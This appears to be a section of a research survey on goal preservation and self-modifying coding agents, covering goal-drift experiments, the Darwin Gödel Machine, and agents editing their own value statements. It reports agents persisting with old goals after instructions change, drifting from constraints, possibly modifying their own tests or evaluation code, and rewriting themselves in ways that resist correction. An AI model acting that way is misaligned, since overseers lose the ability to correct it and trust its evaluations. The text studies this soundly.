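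Menon and colleagues can't tell whether an agent that kept pursuing its old goal was preserving it or had not noticed the change. Switching doesn't show that an agent failed to preserve its goal, either. If its goal was always to follow its current instructions, new instructions work like the signal in the learning patch, and following them preserves the goal. The experiment also gave the agents no warning, but the theory predicts what an agent will do while it still has a goal and can foresee losing it. A better test would announce the change in advance and give the agent some way to prevent it.

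An agent's other preferences may affect how far it drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a constraint to follow over several tasks and found that they drifted more readily in one direction than the other. It identifies three likely factors: the model's existing values, pressure from its surroundings, and the context that builds up as it works. If existing values do contribute, an agent's instructions are only one of its goals.

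### Software that rewrites itself

Programs that edit their own code seem closer to the agents in the theory. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes how later systems replaced the Gödel machine's proof with a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tests its modified versions on a benchmark and keeps an archive of them. A system like this can improve without ever evaluating a rewrite against its own goal, because it uses the benchmark score instead.

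Designers may also forbid the agent to change the parts of the system that evaluate its modifications. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the prompt for each rewrite includes an instruction not to modify the tests, the evaluation or the program that controls how the agent evolves. If the agent leaves these unchanged, it may just be following that instruction.

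Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave agents more freedom. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions. Each session began with a file containing a short statement of values. One statement, "openness", favoured bold changes, and another, "conservation", favoured proven methods. Normally the system restored the statement before every session, but in one experiment the agents could edit it and pass the edited version on. The program had to solve a geometry problem from a programming contest, and these are some of the average final scores over ten runs:

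| Starting values | Statement fixed | Agent can edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

Liang and colleagues tried six starting statements, and the gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from about 60,000 to about 20,000. In a preliminary reading of the edited statements, they found that most had become highly specific to the task and that the statements tended to grow to several times their original length.

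The agents also had a task score to improve, and they may have treated these values as advice on how to improve it rather than as goals to protect. If they had been protecting the values, we would expect the statements to keep their original effect. Editing advice, however, is compatible with preserving the goal of a high score. The edits didn't always help, since agents that started with openness did significantly worse when they could edit it. Everitt and colleagues assumed that an agent knows what its modifications will do, but these agents may not have known.

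Self-modification could make an agent hard to correct even if it never tries to protect its goal. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes a "utility-learning tension", in which a change raises the agent's utility on the evidence it has but damages its ability to learn from new evidence. The danger comes from changes that let the agent fit ever more complicated patterns. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) explains that the usual mathematical guarantees of learning hold only if the models the agent can reach have a fixed limit on their complexity. The argument shows what self-modification can do, but it doesn't measure how often existing agents do it.

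For example, suppose an agent predicts what customers want from the time of day, and its rule is right for 90 of its last 100 orders. It could rewrite itself to store every order under the customer's name. This would make it right for all 100 past orders, but it could no longer predict what a new customer wants. If its designers then corrected it about five customers, it would store those five corrections and change nothing else.
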